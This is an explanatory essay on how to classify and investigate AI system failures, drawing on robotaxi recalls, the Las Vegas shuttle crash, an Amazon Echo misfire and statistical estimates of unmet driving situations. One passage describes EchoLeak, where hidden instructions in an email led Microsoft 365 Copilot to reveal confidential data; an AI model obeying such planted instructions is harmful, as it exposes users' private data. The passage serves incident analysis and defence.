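*No new action when the environment changes* is an output omission. Traffic police in Chinese cities used face recognition cameras to identify jaywalkers and show their faces on public screens. In 2018 the police admitted that a businesswoman had been wrongly shamed this way because her face was in an advertisement on a passing bus. Chanda and Banerjee argue that the system now needed a way to check that a face belonged to a live person. The example fits the factor loosely, because buses carried advertisements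 long before these cameras existed, and checking the image is closer to processing than to output.

Another output omission is having *no way to consult a person or another system*. An example is the Henn-na Hotel, which has a robot staff. If a guest wants to change rooms, the right answer depends on other reservations, when rooms become vacant, how long the guest is staying, and how soon the hotel can fix the guest's current room. A robot that handles one role may have only part of this information, and Chanda and Banerjee found no description of how the robots settled questions that involved more than one role.

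Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, provides the contrasting case. In Portland, an Echo recorded a couple's conversation about hardwood floors and sent it to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. According to Amazon, this happened in five steps:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the device woke up.
2. The software interpreted later talk as a request to send a message.
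3. The device asked aloud who should receive it, and the software matched more talk to a name in the contact list.
4. The device asked whether the name was right, and the software interpreted further talk as "right".
5. The device sent the recording.

Chanda and Banerjee doubt this account because it needs so many misinterpretations in a row. They speculate that inconsistencies between the Echo's software modules may have been the cause. On Amazon's account, the Echo performed only actions its designers had provided, but it did so when nobody had asked it to. Unlike the hotel robots, it could check with a person, and it did so twice without effect.

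### Testing the framework on the shuttle

Chanda and Banerjee put the shuttle case under input, even though the shuttle's sensors tracked the reversing truck until contact. An investigator who takes "input" to mean live sensor data would rule out an input error and move on to processing.

Their choice makes sense if input includes the material developers use to prepare a system before release. Other input omissions they list involve training data that is out of date or has too few records for some groups. Similarly, reversing trucks could have been missing from the situations Navya prepared for, even if the lidars detected this one well. Connecting the horn to the software would not have fixed that omission, because without a rule for reversing trucks the software would not have sounded the horn. Chanda and Banerjee therefore recommend giving developers many more scenarios, including some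 drawn from traffic footage.

By Chanda and Banerjee's own definitions, however, the failure looks more like an output omission. An input omission assumes that the system's processing and available actions are adequate. Yet they write that without the manual controls, sounding the shuttle's horn was "not possible". If so, the software had no horn to use, and another scenario would not have given it one. They describe output omissions as errors that a new mechanism can fix, and an automatic horn would be such a mechanism. If the software could operate the horn but had no rule for doing so, the gap would lie in processing.

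If the missing response is an earlier stop, which they also recommend, the fault is in processing too. The shuttle had working brakes and continuously recorded the truck's position, but its stopping rule used only distance. The stage at fault therefore depends on which missing response the investigator has in mind.

Defining input broadly also leaves few failures to classify under the later stages. The bus advertisement could count as one excluded scenario, "a face on a vehicle", and the hotel case as another, "an unusual request". An investigator who checks input first would stop there in both cases, but Chanda and Banerjee classify both under output. The missing horn fits better under output, though the missing scenario is still worth recording as a possible reason designers did not provide the action.

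### One event, two descriptions

Almost any failure can be described as either an omission or a commission, because doing one thing means not doing others. The shuttle did not sound its horn, which is an omission, and in the same few seconds it stopped in the path of a reversing truck, which is a commission. The Cruise car drove on and failed to stay where it was. The Echo sent a private conversation without establishing that anyone was talking to it.

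The label can easily change, as it did for Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software. The software was more likely to wrongly match photographs of senators of colour with police mugshots, and Banerjee and Chanda suspected that its choice of facial measurements was at fault. In 2020, they suggested that the design omitted measurements on which people of colour vary, and called this an omission error. In 2022, they suggested that it relied on measurements on which people of colour vary little, and called this a commission error.

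Hollnagel (2000), in *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, had already argued that the pair offers no unique way to classify an event. He was writing about human operators, and he had three other objections:

- The pair does not separate how an error shows itself from what caused it.
- The terms refer to classes of incorrect action, and not to specific instances.
- Errors other than omissions are too varied to form a single category.

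Pressing the wrong switch and pressing the right one too late have little in common. Hollnagel preferred "error modes" to the categories of omission and commission. Error modes are specific ways an action can go wrong, similar to the guide words used in hazard analysis. In a simulator experiment, his method predicted error modes with 68% accuracy. The result is about human operators, and he acknowledges that it doesn't settle how to estimate the probability of each error.

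His distinction between how an error appears and what caused it is useful for AI because an investigator can record what the system did separately from what its designers did, as in this table.

| | Designers left something out | Designers included something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The system failed to act | Las Vegas: apparently no provision for warning a reversing truck | Tempe: a rule withheld braking for one second |
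| The system acted wrongly | San Francisco: no provision for a person trapped under the car, so it pulled over | Portland: the Echo's wake-up and confirmation steps accepted background talk |

An omission error in design goes in the left-hand column, whatever the system then did. This rule settles many cases but not all, since someone could still say that Uber's designers left out immediate braking.

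### Where to draw the line

An investigator can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating what the system should have done. *Human error classification and probabilities* (Vatn, 2021) defines omission by whether someone carried out the prescribed activity. *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* quotes Swain's 1989 definition of human error as an action, or a failure to act, outside some limit of acceptability. If step seven of a procedure is to close a valve and the operator leaves it open, that is an omission, whatever else the operator was doing.

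Whether a vehicle's failure counts as omission or commission depends on how the standard is worded. Suppose one rule requires a vehicle to warn any driver backing towards it, and another forbids it to stop within ten metres of a reversing truck. The shuttle in Las Vegas would have broken the warning rule by omission and the stopping rule by commission, and an investigator could fairly record both errors. But if nobody foresaw the situation, there may be no specific rule for it, and the investigator has to use a more general standard, such as what a competent driver would do.

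Engineers can also sort failures by the type of repair they need. Chanda and Banerjee write that input omissions need an additional input and output omissions a new mechanism, whereas commission errors require a change to existing inputs or logic. An engineer could check this against a log of software changes. However, one failure often allows both types of repair. Adding an automatic horn to the shuttle would give it a new behaviour, while increasing its stopping distance from 3 metres to 10 would change one number. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and added crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians.

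Fixing a commission error may also require adding something to the system. In Germany, an Echo played music at full volume in an empty flat after midnight. Chanda and Banerjee classify this as a commission error, but one remedy they suggest is adding a check that the microphones have picked up a human voice. In trained systems, adding is even harder to distinguish from altering. For example, developers who add pictures of revolving doors to a robot's training data then run an algorithm that alters the robot's existing settings.

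Chanda and Banerjee also match omission errors with design flaws and commission errors with implementation flaws, but they warn that the categories are not "airtight". This is the weakest of the three approaches. Designers can specify a harmful action, as Uber's did with the one-second delay, and programmers can omit something the specification requires. If Navya's specification had included a horn rule and a programmer had forgotten it, the shuttle would still have been silent, but because of an implementation flaw. Banerjee and Chanda's 2020 preprint does not fit this mapping either, because it has a heading for commission errors in design. An investigator should still find out whether the code departed from the specification, because if it did, the company would need to check its programming as well as its planning.

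Investigators sort failures most consistently when they use a stated standard and specify whether the label "omission" or "commission" applies to the system's behaviour or to its design.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and a false negative is a wrong "no". False negatives are easy to confuse with omission errors because one failure can be both, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire.

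Chanda and Banerjee classify some false positives as omission errors and others as commission errors. In eastern China, a traffic camera system reported a driver for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face. They classify this false positive as an input omission because the software missed that his hand was empty. They classify Rekognition's wrong matches, which are also false positives, as a commission error.

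A single omission can also produce both types of wrong answer. COMPAS is an American tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and two rates describe its errors:

false positive rate = people wrongly predicted to reoffend ÷ all who did not reoffend

false negative rate = people wrongly predicted not to reoffend ÷ all who did reoffend

Among more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, the false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, while the false negative rates were 28.0% and 47.7%, respectively. Chanda and Banerjee classify the case as a single input omission, in which the training data did not adequately represent different groups. That explanation is their inference, but it illustrates how one gap in preparation could increase false positives for one group and false negatives for another.

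In Las Vegas, the shuttle's software correctly detected an obstacle, so the collision would not count as a false negative for obstacle detection. Developers can often reduce false negatives by making a detector more sensitive, though this also produces more false positives. A more sensitive obstacle detector would not have made the shuttle sound its horn, because the software had no step for deciding whether to warn the truck.

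### A newer scheme for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, programming environments or a customer's bank account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the causes of agent incidents under three headings:

- **System factors** include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
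- **Contextual factors** include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

Omissions appear under all three headings. A gap in the training content is a system factor, and a tool the agent cannot use is a contextual one. Among the cognitive errors, failing to attempt an action is an error of execution, and wrongly defaulting to a rule of thumb is an error of decision-making.

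The scheme is for software agents, but it suits the shuttle quite well. The shuttle's preparation may have had a gap where reversing trucks were concerned, the horn may have been a tool its software could not use, and stopping 3 metres away was its default. An investigator can record all of these as links in one chain. Chanda and Banerjee also accept that a failure can have several causes, but an investigator who follows their order of elimination arrives at a single stage.

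Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish these instructions from a trusted user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. In the first case, developers would need to improve how Copilot recognises such instructions; in the second, they would need to change what it does after recognising them.

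To find out, an investigator would need several records:

- activity logs showing the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs
- the model's reasoning traces, which are the text it produces while working through a task
- documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences.

Ezell and colleagues note that reasoning traces do not always reflect the process that led to an action. Logs may also have been deleted by the time an investigator asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store none by default.

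Chanda and Banerjee's 28 factors are a useful checklist of possible causes for someone working from press reports, and the stages suggest where a repair might go. Ezell and colleagues' scheme is more useful to an investigator who can demand records, because it matches types of cause with the evidence needed to test them. Neither paper reports testing whether two investigators working separately would classify the same case the same way, and the change over Rekognition suggests they might not.

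## Fleet records: recalls, stoppages and blocked roads

An accident investigation usually covers one vehicle on one day, but fleet records can show how many vehicles share a gap in their preparation and whether a software update closes it. Most of the detailed American records since the Cruise accident concern Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By May 2026 Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities and that the cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle".

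A recall of driving software rarely takes a car off the road. The company files a report with NHTSA describing the defect and sends new software or new operating limits to every car. Although the company writes these reports itself, they are the most detailed public account of what the software did.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. According to a letter from NHTSA to the company, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side.

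Waymo's cars had a prepared response to a stopped school bus, which was to stop and wait. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how they came to abandon it:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. A separate feature, meant to keep cars from impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses, favoured moving.
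4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes judged that a waiting car was obstructing the bus. An engineer who tested the waiting rule and the priority rule separately could have passed both. This is closer to a commission error in design than to an omission because the designers had provided both rules, although they had not made sure that waiting for the bus took precedence.

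Waymo counted 3,067 affected vehicles, 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that the software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. On 2 December, after the update was complete, it decided to issue a recall.

The school districts had higher counts. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. The districts counted every illegal pass they knew of, while Waymo counted only citations it had linked to this behaviour. Austin's school district said the 20th citation came after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused.

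On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different sequence from the recall's. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

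A software update that ranks waiting above moving would not prevent this, because the agent's answer indicated that there was nothing to wait for. The car was already in a safe position when it sent its query. Waiting there until the stop arms retracted, regardless of what the agent said, would have complied with the law. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake.

By November 2026, NHTSA had found that most of the school-bus incidents reported in its investigation happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. The regulator opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the query covered 2,895 cars and quoted Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding can both be true, because citations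 may have stopped in the spring after a run of incidents in the winter. The summer holidays would also have reduced the number of school buses the cars met. The query is meant to find what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell how many came from the original defect.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later.

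This is a clearer omission than the school-bus case because the sensors had detected the hazard and the car needed to stop. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping "on higher speed roadways", which suggests the cars had a better response on slower streets. Perhaps the designers thought stopping on a fast road was itself dangerous, but the filing gives no reason.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and every version of the driverless system produced since March 2022. The school-bus defect had lasted about 11 weeks, from the release that introduced it to the first updates. The system may have lacked a response to deep water for four years before a car's encounter with a flood led to the recall.

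On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy gave the cars no new response to a flooded road. Such limits protect passengers quickly, but they work only if the company knows where and when a road will flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to submit an amended report describing one.

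The filing's chronology begins on 20 April, but WPXI, citing the San Antonio Express-News, reported that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April. An earlier event like this helps show what a company could have foreseen. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo saw the two events as the same problem.

### Closed lanes and police directions

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

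Waymo gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of one. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software on all affected cars by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down matters most in situations nobody has described in advance, because the car can do it without having identified the exact arrangement of cones and signs.

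The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of a new filing, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. It filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the events caused no collisions or injuries.

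The 11 events in autumn show that the June update for construction zones did not prepare the fleet for every closed lane. Comparing them with the 13 events in spring cannot establish whether the update failed without a count of the closed lanes the cars met in each season.

In one event behind the California ban, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back while crews clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. No closed lane or cone marked the restriction, so a driver had to infer it from the way the police car was moving. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

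A second recall filed on 19 November followed a collision at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. In AutoSpies' summary, the sequence on 8 May 2026 was:

1. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors.
3. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

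The car recognised the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but only while the officer was in view. A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applies when a van passes in front of the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, six months after the collision. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

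Robotaxis have disrupted emergency scenes for years. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes Cruise cars driving through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines. In one case, a firefighter had to break a car's window to remove the car. The essay adds that Waymo had similar problems. A fire scene may lack the signs that normally close a road, and firefighters may need a vehicle to leave, stay put or reverse, depending on where the hose runs.

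### Why stopping is the usual default

Designers usually make a car stop when the software cannot work out what is happening. A stationary car cannot run into anything, and stopping requires very little understanding of the scene. Stopping also gives remote staff time to look at the camera images. The IEEE Spectrum essay, which is otherwise harshly critical of the industry, calls it an important safety feature.

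Whether it is safe depends largely on the people behind. A driver who has to stop for a stationary car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

where v is the driver's speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver at 40 kilometres an hour needs about 25 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour the distance is about 97 metres. A robotaxi that stops in a quiet street gives most drivers time to react, but one that stops just beyond a bend on a fast road may not.

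Stopping is also a poor choice when an approaching vehicle cannot or will not go around, as the truck in Las Vegas showed. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across oncoming traffic and had a workable path. Halfway through, it braked hard and stopped in the junction because the software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. According to the IEEE Spectrum essay, the Prius was travelling too fast to turn. It went straight on and hit the Cruise car, injuring passengers in both vehicles. Left turns are routine, and a human driver with the same doubt could have finished the turn.

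A stopped car can obstruct others even when the stop does the car no harm. In February 2023, a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street because a passenger door was not fully closed, and traffic backed up behind it. There had been no crash and no danger inside the car, but the system had no way to get the door shut or to wait somewhere else. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or fire engine, sometimes for hours.

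### When many vehicles stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to more than a third of San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Videos showed several of the cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

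Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally asks remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a sudden spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo's preparation was adequate for one car at one junction, but not for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals on the same afternoon.

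An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each sending one request every two hours, and ten remote assistants who can each answer 60 requests an hour. The cars send 400 requests an hour and the staff can answer 600, so few cars wait long. A power cut then raises the rate to three requests an hour for every moving car. If W cars are standing still and waiting for an answer, only the other 800 − W can send new requests, and the queue stops growing when

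3 × (800 − W) = 600

This gives W = 600, so three quarters of the fleet would be stopped in the street for about an hour each, even though no car had broken down and every assistant was working at the normal pace. To prevent the queue, the company would need about 40 assistants instead of ten, or cars that sent fewer than 0.75 requests an hour.

Waymo's update took the second approach. According to Smart Cities Dive, it gives the cars more context about regional power outages, which should let them cross dark signals with fewer requests. During the blackout, Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

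The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars use to reach remote staff. If a car could not send a request, extra staff would have made no difference. A power cut can therefore increase the need for remote help while also blocking access to it. By 2023, about 20 Cruise cars had also lost contact with their operations centre, causing a jam that trapped a driver.

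Smith notes that during the blackout some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. An assistant who handles one car at a time may correctly tell it to go forward when the way is full of other cars awaiting instructions. He suggests treating the cars as parts of one system, so that someone can decide the order in which they leave.

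More than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped one evening in 2026 in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details, so the cause may not have been a missing response. Stopping was still a poor fallback for some passengers. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes people afraid to leave cars that had halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

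A thousand cars running identical software can make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand human drivers usually would not. Five Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days with one update, but only after it has noticed the problem. In a blackout or an earthquake, the company may have only minutes to respond.

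### How the failures compare with crash rates

Waymo's overall crash record is good on the available figures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo told CBS News that its cars have a fivefold reduction, or 80%, in injury crashes of all kinds. These company figures date from late 2025. NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

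The failures in this section are rare relative to the amount of driving. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, the 12 citations in Waymo's school-bus recall come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The 13 construction-zone events from 11 April to 18 May 2026 come to about one per 200,000 trips. Both rates are rough and probably understate the problem, because most miles involve no stopped school bus and most trips may not use a freeway. A rate per stopped school bus or per closed lane would be much higher, and it would be a better measure of whether the cars were prepared.

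The crash figures measure only how often people are hurt across all driving. A car that freezes in a junction and blocks a fire engine may even improve the crash rate, since low speeds make serious injuries less likely. Any harm to the people waiting for the engine would not be counted as a Waymo crash.

These failures are therefore weak evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus had human drivers. The failures are much stronger evidence that a fleet with a low crash rate can still be unprepared for floods, blackouts or police directions. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs information about both crash rates and readiness for these situations.

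### What the records leave out

School buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so Austin's school district could count violations without Waymo's help. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, gives "Media Reports" as the reason for it. People seldom count robotaxi incidents around fire engines, flooded roads and construction sites, so the large number of known school-bus incidents partly reflects better observation.

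NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order is a poor source on most of the events described here, because a car that passes a school bus or blocks a street without hitting anything has not crashed. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into whether reports met the order's requirements.

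Even a reported crash can be hard to match to a recall. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of a Waymo collision in Austin in May 2026. The car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then entered it after cross traffic cleared and collided with a passenger car. This is probably the crash behind the November recall, but an outsider cannot be sure because the day and street names are blacked out.

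Companies hold most of the remaining evidence. Waymo identifies affected vehicles from its own records and decides which events to attribute to a defect. In its three recall reports from December 2025 to July 2026, the field for describing the cause is blank, although the school-bus and construction-zone reports include some explanation elsewhere. Its cars made 7,000 successful crossings during the blackout, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times a car stalled.

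A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Cautious drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones, and companies test on different roads, so a lower count of disengagements does not necessarily mean a system is better prepared. The counts also leave out requests that a driverless car sends while it stays in automated mode, such as the Waymo car's query about the school bus.

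Omissions that cause no visible harm rarely appear in any of these sources. A robotaxi may fail to warn a cyclist about an opening door, and the cyclist swerves in time. Another may wait ten minutes behind a parked van because it has no suitable way to pass. Neither event necessarily leads to a citation or a crash report, and the company may miss the first in its own logs unless someone has already decided to search for missing warnings. NHTSA had a similar problem with the school buses. It judged the likelihood of earlier, unreported incidents to be "high", given the miles Waymo's cars had driven, but it had to ask Waymo to find them.

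## Estimating how many situations remain unmet

Fleet records cover situations that went wrong and that somebody noticed. A company deciding whether its cars are ready also needs some idea of which situations the cars have not met yet. Statisticians worked on this problem long before driverless cars existed, and some of their methods require little more than a well-kept log.

### Why no list is complete

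Banerjee and Chanda compare designing an AI system to writing a contract. They cite a 1986 article by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart to show that no contract can specify what to do in every contingency. They argue that a developer's list of situations can't be complete either, just as no sample fully represents a population. The comparison also suggests a remedy. People who sign a contract often agree on who will decide in situations it doesn't cover, and a fallback in a vehicle serves a similar purpose.

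Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) note in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that anyone can make a new type of driving scenario by adding an object, such as a kangaroo, to an old one. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry safety standards centres on hazards that somebody has specifically identified. They argue that driving in an open world without a human raises many more safety concerns than these hazards.

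Some gaps are still avoidable. Banerjee and Chanda also blame commercial haste, which leaves too few scenarios on the list, and departments that work in isolation. No list can be complete, but that doesn't justify leaving out a reversing delivery truck, which is an ordinary sight in a city centre.

An incomplete list may also leave very little risk. Suppose the kinds of encounter on some route have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. A list of the first 20 omits infinitely many kinds, yet it covers all but about one encounter in a million. What matters is a sum over the kinds that are missing:

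risk from unmet kinds = Σ fᵢ × qᵢ × sᵢ

Here f is how often a kind of situation occurs, q is the chance that the system's general behaviour handles it badly, and s is the harm when it does. The incompleteness argument shows only that some kinds are missing, which is no reason to think the sum is large.

### Events that have not happened yet

Surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations face a similar question about f. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule they credit to the statistician James Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is above 30.

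The same rule works for hours of driving. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

At any higher rate, n hours without an event would have been less than 5% likely.

The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours. The Las Vegas Sun reported in September 2018, shortly before the pilot ended, that officials had counted more than 27,000 rides and one minor crash. The rule of three covers only events that did not occur, so it applies to hitting a pedestrian but not to colliding with a reversing truck, which happened once. If the shuttle also hit no pedestrians in its last weeks, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 1,515, or about one per 505 hours. A shuttle that hit a pedestrian every 505 hours on average would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the pilot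 without hitting any, so 1,515 hours are too few to rule out that rate. The limit is not an estimate of how often the shuttle would hit someone.

The limit applies to future driving only if that driving resembles the pilot. According to the NTSB, the shuttle's planners restricted it to right turns, and it travelled well below its top speed and did not run in severe weather. Its hours in the pilot therefore provide no evidence about how it would handle left turns or snow.

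The vehicle also has to stay the same. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update, perhaps one a week, potentially invalidates earlier experience. If the count restarted with each weekly update, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's was in late 2025, could never show an upper limit on the event rate below one per 670,000 miles. To keep counting its older miles, a company needs an argument that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

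*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that adding several of these limits together makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose an engineer lists 100 kinds of collision before the pilot and none of them happens. Adding up 100 separate limits gives a combined limit of one collision every five hours. The engineer can instead treat all 100 kinds as one group and apply the rule once, which gives a limit of one collision every 505 hours.

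That shortcut works only for kinds of situations the engineer named in advance, which excludes "everything that did not happen" because nobody could have defined that group before seeing the results.

### The chance of meeting a new kind

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, deals with that group. It uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a log, N₁, and the total number of encounters, n:

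chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N₁ ÷ n

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If we take one encounter out of the log, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind appeared once. If we do this separately for every encounter, the share that would have been new is N₁ ÷ n.

In an invented example, a shuttle operator records 10,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into kinds, 120 of which appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log is 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%, which is about one in 83. Misapplying the rule of three to all the missing kinds together would give 0.03%, which is 40 times lower.

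Estimating how many kinds of situation remain unmet is much harder than estimating the chance of meeting one. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* illustrates this with numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. In five samples of 100 draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw would be a new number ranged from 84% to 96%, and the true figure was about 90% each time. The estimates of how many numbers existed ranged from 575 to 2,450.

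Ecologists have the same difficulty counting species, and often estimate only the minimum number they haven't seen. Anne Chao's formula gives this minimum as about N₁² ÷ (2N₂), where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 60 kinds appeared twice in the shuttle log, the estimated minimum would be 120 missing kinds. There is no maximum, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist without appearing in the log.

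A trained system may handle a kind of situation it has seen once little better than one it has never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to kinds with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. It applies this to edge sensing, in which small devices process their own sensor data, but the idea also applies to vehicles. In the shuttle log, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind seen at most once is about (N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, or 2.4%, which is double the original figure. For a system that needs dozens of examples of each kind, the chance of meeting a kind with too few examples would be higher still.

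All these estimates treat encounters as independent draws from a fixed mixture, but real encounters cluster. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the examples of blizzards, wildfires, clock changes and Halloween costumes. An estimate from a June log may be good for July but bad for 31 October. The San Francisco blackout is a more serious case, because a previously occasional kind of encounter suddenly made up much of a day's driving.

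### Many rare kinds or a few common ones

When a new kind of situation causes trouble, developers usually repair the software and continue driving. How much this helps depends on how the risk is distributed across kinds of situation. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary vehicles that each have an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. The table uses Koopman's figures, from which the number of different kinds of surprise seen in testing is calculated.

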